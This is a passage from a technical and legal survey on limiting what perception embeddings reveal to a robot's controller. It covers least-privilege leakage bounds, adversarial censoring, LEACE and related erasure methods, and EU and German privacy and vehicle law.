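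Stadler and colleagues consider a user who sends a company a representation Z of some data so that the company can work out an answer Y. They treat the ability to infer an attribute as a privilege. In a robot, the perception module corresponds to the user and the controller to the company. The company has to learn Y, so it also learns whatever Y implies, and this is the fundamental leakage of the task. In the school example, the task bit alone lets an observer guess correctly 80% of the time whether a pedestrian is a child. No representation can lower that figure while still delivering the correct answer.

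What a designer can hope to limit is the conditional leakage, meaning whatever Z reveals beyond Y. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr[guessing S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guessing S correctly from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ

Both probabilities assume the best possible guesser. If γ is 0, Z adds nothing to what the answer already reveals. If an observer could guess "child" correctly 80% of the time from the answer alone and 88% of the time from the answer and the representation together, the ratio would be 1.1.

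The theorem measures usefulness in the same way, as the accuracy of predicting Y from Z divided by the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If every answer has a nonzero probability of being right for every input, a representation whose usefulness exceeds 2^γ cannot satisfy the principle with parameter γ.

Suppose that half of all pedestrians at a crossing step into the road and that a representation predicts which ones with 95% accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the gain is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. There is then some attribute that an observer with the representation can guess correctly at least 1.9 times as often as an observer who knows only what the pedestrian did. This minimum rises as the predictions become more accurate.

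The proof has three steps. First, the largest possible gain over all attributes is called maximal leakage, an idea that comes from computer security, according to *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025). It equals log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x), where max_x P(z|x) is the probability of message z given the input most likely to produce it. Second, if every answer Y is possible for every input, learning Y never rules out an input, so the maximum is the same whether or not the observer knows Y. Third, an observer could also try to guess Y itself from Z, so the gain in predicting Y cannot exceed the maximum.

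### What the theorem rules out

The theorem applies to every method of producing a representation, including every kind of bottleneck. But it shows only that some attribute leaks, and that attribute may not interest anyone.

Suppose that the street robot's perception module sends only one bit, its prediction of whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and that the prediction is right 95% of the time in both directions. Each pedestrian also has a tag from 1 to 20. Those for whom the prediction was wrong have tag 20, and everyone else has a tag from 1 to 19, assigned at random. An observer who knows only what the pedestrian did has a 5% chance of guessing the tag. An observer who also has the prediction can see when it was wrong, and so guesses tag 20 correctly every time and the other tags one time in 19. The chance of a correct guess is then 0.05 + 0.95/19, or 10%, which is double the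 original chance and more than the factor of 1.9 that the theorem requires.

This tag is a valid attribute under the definition, but it isn't sensitive. The same bit adds much less information about an attribute of the pedestrian, such as age. If the wrong predictions are distributed randomly among pedestrians, the bit can improve on what their behaviour reveals by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

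The factor is also relative to the observer's chance of guessing the attribute beforehand. If that chance is already above 53%, it cannot rise by a factor of 1.9, because it would exceed 100%. For a rare attribute, the same factor may mean a rise from one in a million to 1.9 in a million. The result doesn't show that a useful representation must leak race, age or identity, and a designer may still be able to hide any one of them.

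The assumption about uncertain answers matters just as much. If the input completely determines the answer, perception can send only that answer, which reveals nothing beyond itself. In the three-bit example, the task bit is perfectly useful and has zero conditional leakage. Judging whether a box two metres ahead overlaps the robot's path is close to this case, since geometry determines the answer. Predicting whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb involves uncertainty, because two people who look identical to the camera may do different things. Training a controller to copy human operators also introduces uncertainty, since operators don't always react alike. Other tasks fall between these extremes, with some inputs that determine the answer and others that leave it uncertain. Stadler and colleagues leave the question of what is achievable in those tasks to future work.

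Stadler and colleagues' conclusion that least privilege cannot preserve more accuracy than local differential privacy also seems too strong. Local differential privacy requires that no message be more than 2^ε times as likely for one input as for any other. They reason from the fact that every representation that meets this standard also satisfies least privilege with γ equal to ε. But with both parameters set to 1, least privilege allows the street robot to send its one-bit prediction unaltered, with 95% accuracy. Differential privacy would require it to randomly flip the bit a third of the time, reducing accuracy to 65%.

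### Leakage in trained networks

The experiments add evidence that the theorem cannot provide, because they concern attributes people care about. Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs labelled for many attributes. They chose 12 that are partly a matter of opinion, such as "smiling", "attractive" and "oval face", so that the assumption about uncertain answers would plausibly hold. They trained a small network to predict each attribute, then tried to infer each of the others from the features in the network's last layer. One observer had only the correct answer to the task, and another also had the features.

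Some leakage came from the answers alone. "Attractive" and "male" have a correlation of about −0.31 in these labels, so a service's attractiveness ratings also reveal a little about each person's sex. The people in the photographs would probably not expect that.

For each of the 12 tasks, the features leaked at least one other attribute by a larger factor than the network's own gain in accuracy. Features trained to detect smiling helped show whether a person was white, and features trained to detect oval faces revealed a good deal about gender. Using earlier layers or a larger network led to the same result. So did using a large set of Texas hospital records, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to faces.

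Comparing leakage with usefulness can make the result look worse than it is. If 80% of people have the same label, even a perfect network gains only a factor of 1.25 over always guessing that label, and the gain for another attribute can exceed this without much leakage. The networks were also trained without an information bottleneck. A good bottleneck might have reduced the leakage, although the theorem sets a minimum in that case too.

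Stadler and colleagues then retrained each face network with a penalty on the attribute it had leaked most. That attribute became harder to infer, but in every case another one now leaked by more than the network's gain in accuracy. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. Because of it, designers can't promise that a network will reveal nothing except the answer, but a designer who is worried about one particular attribute may accept a leak of a different one.

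## Removing named attributes from an embedding

A designer can remove one named attribute in two main ways. Adversarial censoring trains the network that produces the embedding against a model trained to predict the attribute. Concept erasure edits the embeddings without changing the network, so that a given class of models can no longer recover the attribute.

### Training an encoder against a reader

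Adversarial censoring trains three networks together. An encoder E turns a picture x into an embedding E(x), a classifier C predicts the task answer y from the embedding, and a reader D predicts the attribute s from the same embedding. The objective is

min over E and C, max over D, of the average of γ log p_D(s | E(x)) − log p_C(y | E(x))

Here p_D is the probability the reader assigns to the correct attribute, and p_C is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. Training adjusts the reader to raise the total, and the encoder and classifier to lower it. The number γ sets how much weight training puts on hiding the attribute relative to doing the task.

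Suppose an engineer censors the street robot's encoder for age with γ = 1, using equal numbers of children and adults. If the reader gives the correct age group a probability of 0.9, the first term is log 0.9, or −0.11. Reducing the reader to guessing lowers the term to log 0.5, or −0.69, which improves the objective by 0.59. Training would favor this change even if it lowered the classifier's probability for the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.8, because that would worsen the objective by only 0.17.

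Song and Shmatikov tested this method in 2019, along with a variant of the information bottleneck that also penalizes information about the attribute. They then trained a new reader on the finished embeddings. Each cell in the middle columns gives the accuracy without censoring, with adversarial censoring, and with the bottleneck variant.

| Task | Task accuracy | Hidden attribute | Attribute accuracy | Guessing |
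|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (UTKFace) | 90.4 / 90.2 / 88.2% | Race | 62.2 / 53.3 / 53.3% | 42.5% |
| Gender (FaceScrub) | 98.8 / 97.9 / 97.7% | Identity | 33.7 / 30.2 / 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor | 91.4 / 90.8 / 89.8% | Kind of scene | 31.0 / 12.6 / 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Identity from heads | 77.3 / 52.0 / 29.6% | Same photograph | 88.0 / 70.0 / 82.0% | 68.5% |

In most cases the attribute stayed readable, the task suffered, or both. The bottleneck variant ruined the network that identified people from their heads, and a new reader was still right 82% of the time about whether two heads came from the same photograph. But the same variant almost completely hid the kind of scene while lowering task accuracy by only 1.6 points, so Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such information is too strong.

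Earlier researchers had reported better results for adversarial censoring because they tested it with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the one used in training. Song and Shmatikov used the same architecture for both classifiers. They also found that increasing the censoring strength, γ, hurt task performance on FaceScrub while barely affecting attribute inference, and made race easier to infer on UTKFace.

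They then built a stronger attack called de-censoring. The attacker trains a separate, uncensored network to recognise the attribute, then trains a small network to convert censored embeddings into an approximation of the uncensored network's features. Predicting race from the converted embeddings raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%, which recovers about two thirds of what adversarial censoring had hidden. Accuracy rose only to 54.3% against the bottleneck variant, which discards information about the picture as a whole and so leaves less to recover.

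Censoring also needs training pictures from every group, so it could not have hidden race in Song and Shmatikov's single-race classifiers.

The effect of censoring also depends on which layer the engineer censors. When Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of the FaceScrub network, the layers before it were still useful for building a model that identifies people. Censoring an early layer prevented this, but with γ = 1 it reduced the gender classifier to guessing. A lower γ reduced its accuracy by less than two points. For the street robot, censoring the exported layer would be enough to restrict the controller, which receives nothing else, but not the company, which has the whole network.

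### Later adversarial methods

Later methods mostly work on the embeddings of a frozen network. One of the best tested is TEMPER, which Öztürk and colleagues designed to remove gender or ethnicity from ArcFace embeddings while keeping them usable for face recognition. It converts each 512-number embedding into a shorter list, in which each number is a weighted sum of the original ones. Training adjusts the weights to make a separate attribute classifier as uncertain as possible. This is a better target than making the classifier wrong, because anyone could reverse answers that were always wrong.

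The simplest way to make the classifier uncertain is to give everyone the same embedding, which would make face recognition impossible. To prevent this, Öztürk and colleagues begin with the principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, so the shortened embeddings can distinguish people from the start. They also penalise any change in the similarity between two pictures of the same person.

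They tested each method with readers trained after the method was finished, and again counted only the strongest reader's result. This precaution was necessary because, in one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, but a new reader scored at least 62.2% on the same embeddings.

Before attributes were removed, ArcFace accepted 97.6% of same-person pairs at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000. When Öztürk and colleagues required every reader to score at most 52.5% on gender, TEMPER accepted 82.4% of same-person pairs and the best earlier method accepted 76.7%. When readers were limited to 27.5% on ethnicity (chance is 25%), TEMPER accepted 79.6%. SensitiveNets and PASS, two earlier methods that also train against an attribute detector, never brought gender accuracy down to 70%.

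Adversarial training can now bring new readers close to chance, but here it made the system miss 17.6% of same-person pairs instead of 2.4%. Some loss is unavoidable in face recognition. A person's recorded gender doesn't change from one picture to the next, so an embedding that identifies someone perfectly also reveals their recorded gender to anyone who can look them up. This conflict doesn't arise for a street robot that doesn't need to recognise people.

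Much of TEMPER's effect comes from shortening the embedding. Keeping only the first 22 principal components, which requires no attribute labels, lowered the best reader's accuracy on gender from 96.0% to 58.4%. Training TEMPER at the same length lowered it further, to 52.2%. But shortening alone couldn't bring gender accuracy close to chance without ruining recognition. At the 52.5% limit, the shortened embedding accepted only 5.1% of same-person pairs.

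The ethnicity results also depend on the source of the reader's training data. Öztürk and colleagues had trained the readers on the same collection as TEMPER. When they trained new readers on part of the test collection and tested them on other people in it, ethnicity leakage rose above the 27.5% limit in every setting they tried. In one setting, leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. A delivery company that tuned the removal on public photographs could similarly underestimate how much ethnicity information could be recovered by a reader trained on its own street footage.

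### Linear erasure

An engineer can calculate a linear erasure directly, without training against a reader. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a linear reader can do no better than a constant guess, measured by the kind of error classifiers normally minimise in training, if and only if every group has the same average embedding. A linear reader's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding. So if children and adults have the same average embedding, every linear reader gives them the same average score, and the best it can do is ignore the embedding.

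Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of weighted sums plus a constant. For an embedding x, it computes

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ)

The steps are:

1. Subtract the average embedding μ.
2. Apply A, which rescales and decorrelates the numbers so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction.
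3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies in the directions where the groups' averages differ.
4. Apply A⁺, which undoes the rescaling, and subtract the result from x.

An attribute with two values has only one such direction. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are children and, after rescaling, children average 1.8 in this direction and adults −0.2. The overall average is 0, and LEACE sets every pedestrian's value in this direction to 0. In the rescaled space, the values in the other 767 directions of a 768-number embedding do not change.

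Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on embeddings that the language model BERT produced from short biographies. They erased gender from the embeddings, then used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. An engineer who retrains a controller after erasing an attribute should therefore measure its behaviour again.

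The guarantee does not cover non-linear readers. If half of all children have a value of −1 in some direction, the other half have 1, and every adult has 0, both groups average 0, but a reader that squares the value can separate them perfectly. Trained networks seem to leave much information in this form. When Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to ArcFace embeddings, a linear reader's accuracy on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network's went from 95.8% to 96.0%. A deep controller could therefore still use the erased attribute. Erasure can still change what simple heads do, as it did with the underdiagnosis gaps in chest X-rays.

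Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear reader without destroying other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Researchers have nevertheless built methods aimed at non-linear readers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents one that trains an encoder to remove the attribute, with or without labels for the task. It warns that training the encoder too long before erasure can produce features too complex for the method to constrain.

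The guarantee also does not cover new data. LEACE makes the groups' average embeddings equal for the people whose data the engineer used to calculate the edit, but the averages will differ slightly for other people. The calculation ensures that a linear reader performs at chance on the original data, so that result is not evidence of protection.

### Persona's identity projection

Removing identity is harder than removing gender because there are as many identities as people, and most of the people a robot meets will be absent from the data used to calculate the edit. George and colleagues used a linear projection to address this. They averaged the pictures of each of 320 people, found the directions that accounted for most of the differences between the averages, and deleted them. They deleted 192 of CLIP's 512 directions.

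The table gives the true-accept rates of a linear probe on people not used to fit the projection, at the same target of one false accept in 10,000. The ranges again cover probes trained on 1, 4 or 16 pictures per person. The last column gives the results with the projection fitted on the other set of celebrities.

| Test set | Encoder | No projection | Fitted on same set | Fitted on other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
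| CelebA-20 | CLIP | 16.4–19.8% | 11.9–15.4% | 10.2–10.9% |
| CelebA-20 | DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7% | 3.5–4.4% | 3.7–4.2% |
| CelebA-20 | DINOv3 | 4.5–6.8% | 2.1–2.8% | 1.9–2.5% |
| CelebA-20 | SSCD | 6.6–9.8% | 3.6–4.4% | 3.4–4.5% |
| VGGFace2-20 | CLIP | 3.5–14.1% | 0.1–2.7% | 4.6–13.0% |
| VGGFace2-20 | DINOv2 | 1.5–5.0% | 0.0–1.5% | 2.0–3.7% |
| VGGFace2-20 | DINOv3 | 3.1–9.6% | 0.4–0.9% | 0.4–2.0% |
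| VGGFace2-20 | SSCD | 1.2–4.5% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.2–0.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the projection reduces linear access to identity to "near-chance". That is roughly true of several results, but not of CLIP on CelebA-20, where the probe still matched between 10% and 15% of same-person pairs, compared with about 0.01% expected by chance at this threshold. In one case the projection seemed to make identity easier to recover. With one picture per person, CLIP's match rate on VGGFace2-20 rose from 3.5% to 13.0% after George and colleagues applied the projection fitted on CelebA-20.

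The small number of different-person pairs may explain some of this. In the shorter second run, CLIP's rate on CelebA-20 started at 7.3% and fell to 3.5%. With 16 pictures per person, the projection lowered CLIP's rate by about a third in the first run and about half in the second. Fitting the projection on more people did not reliably help either. In another test on CelebA-20, CLIP's rate was 3.5% with 320 people, 6.7% with 640 and with 1,280, and 1.5% with 2,000.

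After the projection, a small neural network's rate for CLIP on CelebA-20 fell from 18.3–26.9% to 0.5–1.8%, surprisingly far below the linear probe's. A neural network can do anything a linear probe can, so the most likely explanation is that it was not trained well enough to use the information still in the embedding.

The projection generally reduced accuracy only slightly on unrelated tasks. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, CLIP kept 98.3% of its original accuracy when software classified each picture by its nearest neighbours, and DINOv3 kept 97.3%, but SSCD, which was built to find copied pictures, kept 85.4%. An engineer using a DINO model could therefore use the projection to reduce a small leak further with little loss of accuracy, though one using CLIP would still have a sizeable leak.

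### Leakage among people with the same task answer

All these methods are designed to prevent a reader that has only the embedding from recovering the erased attribute. A controller also works out the answer to its task, and that answer can make the attribute readable again.

Let W be 1 if a pedestrian is in the street robot's way and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult. Suppose that 80% of children and 20% of adults are in the way, and that the embedding contains the number Z − 1.667W. The average of this number is 1 − 1.667 × 0.8 = −0.33 for children and 0 − 1.667 × 0.2 = −0.33 for adults. Because the averages are equal, a linear reader can't use the number to tell children from adults, and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But anyone who knows W can add 1.667W and get Z exactly.

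*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the task and the embedding stays useful to linear readers. Suppose 80% of children and 20% of adults are in the way, and a linear score averages g₁ for pedestrians in the way and g₀ for the others, regardless of age. The score then averages 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀ for children and 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀ for adults. Erasure requires the difference, 0.6(g₁ − g₀), to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, which makes the score's average useless for the task. Any linear score that still separates the task's answers on average after erasure must therefore differ between children and adults who have the same answer.

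Stronger erasure does not avoid the problem. Even if an embedding on its own reveals nothing about the attribute, including to a non-linear model, a theorem by He and colleagues shows that it must have conditional leakage to be useful for an associated task. Stadler and colleagues' similar theorem establishes only that some attribute leaks, whereas this one concerns the attribute the designer named.

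Erasure also makes the task harder for linear readers. He and colleagues derived a formula for the loss, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose half of the pedestrians are children and that, before erasure, a linear score separates pedestrians in the way from the others with an AUC of 0.90. The formula shows the AUC falling to about 0.70 for comparing children in the way with adults who are not, and rising to 0.98 for comparing adults in the way with children who are not. Pairs of the second kind are much rarer, so the overall AUC drops to about 0.77. In return for this loss, erasure hides only the association between age and the task, which the controller learns anyway when it works out who is in the way.

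Their alternative, TC-LEACE, gives the attribute's groups the same average embedding within each task answer. In the example, it would equalise the averages for children and adults among pedestrians who are in the way, and separately among those who are not. This removes up to two directions instead of one. It preserves the association between the attribute and the task, so a reader can still infer whatever the task's answer implies about the attribute.

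### Results on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both methods on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. They used embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 and two other general encoders. After LEACE, a linear reader that wasn't given the task's answer predicted the secret for new people with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for readers that were given the answer and could be non-linear. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place.

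TC-LEACE did not hide much more than LEACE, lowering those AUCs by less than 0.01. It was supposed to cause a smaller loss on the task. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that came from comparing people who differed in the secret attribute, but it did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the statistical test that He and colleagues fixed in advance.

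The task and the secret were more strongly associated in the chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital. The secret was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO.

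| What the reader predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear reader | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, a reader could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Comparing overall AUCs would miss this leak, because the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886, while a reader without the diagnosis reached only 0.804 after LEACE. To find the leak, an auditor has to test within each task answer.

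TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear reader's loss on the task but left roughly the same conditional leakage. Neither method stopped non-linear readers from recovering the attribute. Another method, which subtracts the part of each embedding that the attribute predicts, increased conditional leakage, raising a neural network's AUC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

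Few patients had a tube without a pneumothorax, which limits how precisely the tube can be erased within that group. He and colleagues had about 100 such images from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Calculating the edits on the same embeddings they later attacked removed this source of error. A linear reader given the diagnosis then had AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Too little data therefore doesn't fully explain the leak that remained after LEACE.

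### Naming and labelling the attribute

Every method in this section except plain shortening requires labels for a named attribute. Persona's projection needed several pictures of each of 320 known people, and TEMPER needed each person's identity as well as their gender or ethnicity. LEACE, TC-LEACE, TEMPER and the projection need these labels only during fitting. After that, each is a fixed calculation that the robot can apply to unlabelled pedestrians.

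If the engineer uses TC-LEACE, the labels have to cover combinations of attribute and task answer as well as single attributes. He et al. required at least 50 examples of each combination. If 10% of pedestrians are children and 20% of those children are out of the robot's way, only 2% of pedestrians are children who are out of the way. The delivery company would need to label about 2,500 pedestrians to expect 50 such children, and more for a precise result.

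To hide race from the controller, the company would have to collect pictures of pedestrians and record each pedestrian's race. It would have to do the same for every other attribute on its list, and any attribute nobody thought to list would stay in the embedding.

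## What privacy law and privacy by design require

In the European Union, a delivery company that recorded pedestrians' race to hide it from its robot would need a specific legal justification, because race is one of the most strictly protected kinds of personal data. EU law also requires companies to limit the personal data they process, which is a reason to restrict what reaches the robot's controller.

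### From engineering advice to legal duty

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy commissioner, developed the idea in the 1990s, and one of her principles was that the protective setting should be the default. To follow this approach, before training the controller, the street robot's engineers would decide which fields perception may send. If they trained the controller on full embeddings and removed information later, they would have to retrain and retest it.

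The idea became a legal duty in 2018, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), began to apply. Two principles in Article 5 matter most here. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

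The data must be adequate, so minimisation does not justify withholding what the robot needs to avoid people. What else the company may process depends largely on how it words its purpose. If the purpose is to deliver food without hitting anyone, the company will struggle to justify processing a passer-by's apparent sex. Article 5 does not accept a purpose as vague as "improving our services", because it could justify almost anything.

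Article 25 applies these principles to design. An organisation must take suitable technical and organisational measures when it chooses how to process data and during the processing itself, though it may take cost and the state of the art into account. By default, it may process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This limit covers the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and accessibility (*Article 25 data protection by design and by default*). The limit on the extent of processing seems to affect the interface between perception and the controller. A limit on collection alone would not, because the street robot's camera takes the same picture whatever perception passes on.

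Bygrave (2017) finds in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that Article 25 supports privacy by design much more strongly than earlier European law did, but criticises it as unclear about methods and poorly communicated to engineers. Article 25 binds the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which would usually be the delivery company and not the developer of the backbone.

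The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, provides some of the missing detail. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) emphasise that measures must be effective and that the organisation must be able to demonstrate this. Deleting a field called "age" would be weak evidence of effectiveness if a probe could still infer age from the remaining fields.

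The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) include a case that closely resembles feature minimisation. Some insurers set premiums according to how people drive. According to Telematics Wire's *EDPB issues guidelines on Connected Cars*, the guidelines recommend that these insurers receive only numerical scores, so the detailed driving data can stay with whoever calculates them.

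However, these guidelines are mainly about drivers and passengers. CMS's *EDPB issues guidelines on Connected Cars* explains that they focus on data inside the vehicle and data exchanged with devices connected to it. They leave the filming of public places to national law. They are useful for the street robot only by analogy, because its cameras mostly record passers-by.

### Whether an embedding is personal or biometric data

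The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable without a name if somebody could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. The street robot's embeddings come with a time and a place, and the company may also have the video, so it would be hard for the company to argue that the embeddings are anonymous.

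A supplier that received only the embeddings might have a better argument. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because that depends on whether the holder could realistically identify anyone. The supplier would still be taking a risk, since Bajar and colleagues could often match two brain scans of the same person from embeddings alone.

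The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. An ArcFace embedding easily fits this definition. A DINOv3 embedding of a passer-by may not, because such embeddings matched faces poorly in Persona's tests.

The strictest rules are in Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers special categories of personal data. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes racial or ethnic origin, health, religious beliefs and biometric data used for unique identification, but not age or sex.

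Article 9 covers data "revealing" racial origin, but it is unclear whether this includes an embedding that encodes race if nobody extracts that information. In 2022 the Court of Justice interpreted Article 9 broadly, ruling that it can cover information that reveals a person's sexual orientation only indirectly, such as the name of their partner. Applied literally to cameras, that interpretation would give almost every street photograph special protection.

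The EDPB took a narrower view of cameras in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Ordinary footage comes under Article 9 if an organisation processes it to deduce special-category data. In one example, Article 9 doesn't apply to a shop that classifies customers by age and gender to choose advertisements, without creating templates that could identify them. By this reasoning, information about race that a backbone encodes becomes special-category data only when an engineer adds a head to read it.

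Neither the guidelines nor the rulings deal with embeddings from general vision models, so this remains an inference. In a December 2024 opinion on a related question, the EDPB concluded that an AI model trained on personal data can be anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If regulators applied the same test to embeddings, probe results would be relevant evidence. Whether data is personal depends on what somebody could do with it, but whether Article 9 applies often depends on the organisation's purpose.

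### Categorisation and functions added later

The EU's AI Act also regulates systems that sort people by their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. An embedding that cannot identify anyone could therefore still be biometric data under the Act.

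The act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to specific categories. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that do this to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list again omits age and sex, but a system that categorises people by them would probably count as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

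A backbone that happens to encode race does not meet the definition, because its purpose is not to sort people by race. The small "child" head that an engineer could add to the street robot probably would meet it. An exception covers categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons, but the robot does not need to greet only adults in order to deliver food. Adding the head in a software update could therefore change the robot's legal status, even if its camera and backbone stayed the same.

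Companies add such functions to products that people already own. In December 2025, Amazon began offering a feature called Familiar Faces on its Ring video doorbells in the United States. Owners who turn it on can name the people who come to their door, and the system then identifies those people by name in its alerts. To recognise familiar faces, it also has to analyse the faces of strangers, who have not consented. Amazon did not offer the feature in Illinois, where a company needs written consent to collect a scan of someone's face geometry, or in Texas or Portland, Oregon, which also have laws on biometrics.

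In the EU, a company that added this feature would be processing biometric data to identify people, so Article 9 of the GDPR would apply. Purpose limitation would also require the company to justify the new use of its footage, but neither rule makes the feature technically harder to add.

### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

German law restricts how an automated vehicle may use personal characteristics in one situation, when it cannot avoid endangering somebody's life. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published 20 rules in the BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). One rule prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident, as a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, also notes. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another,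 but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Germany made part of this binding in 2021. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the official text of the country's road traffic act, requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce damage.
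- If the vehicle must harm one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If the vehicle must endanger one person's life or another's, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

The statute does not list the characteristics, so it may cover more than the four the commission named. The wording is the same in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text from November 2023 and the version amended in May 2026.

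The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles. Its technical requirements prohibit weighting people by personal characteristics or subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle to those of people inside. But they recommend that the vehicle consider road users' vulnerability when it tries to avoid or mitigate a collision, and they list wheelchair users among the road users it may need to detect and respond to.

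Restricting inputs is a difficult way to stop a controller from weighing lives by personal characteristics. A controller that never receives age cannot weigh lives by it, except through proxies such as height. But knowing that someone uses a wheelchair helps the controller predict how they will move, and it also reveals something about their physical constitution. The controller may use this information to leave more room, but not to decide whose life to put at risk. Withholding it would prevent both uses, so the designer has to restrict the controller's decisions as well as its inputs.

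The prohibition is also limited to cases where the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone's life, so a vehicle may still slow down near a school because children run into the road.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

A company that follows data minimisation strictly will not record anyone's age or race, but it then cannot tell whether its robot fails to see some groups more often than others. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 adults and 200 children, and the detector misses 50 adults and 20 children. The miss rate is 5% for adults and 10% for children. Without age labels, the company would see only the overall rate of 5.8%.

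The company can usually make such labels for age and sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules, as long as it has a lawful basis and keeps no more than it needs. Race requires a further justification under Article 9. The AI Act originally gave one only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed and market them under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and systems that are not high-risk.

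| | Original AI Act | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use special-category data to test for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| Condition | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Start of duties for high-risk uses such as biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
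| Machinery | Covered directly by the AI Act | Covered mainly by machinery law |

The extension was made because deployers can also cause bias and systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate. According to the National Law Review, while the proposal was under discussion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text kept the stricter standard.

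Article 4a sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
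4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

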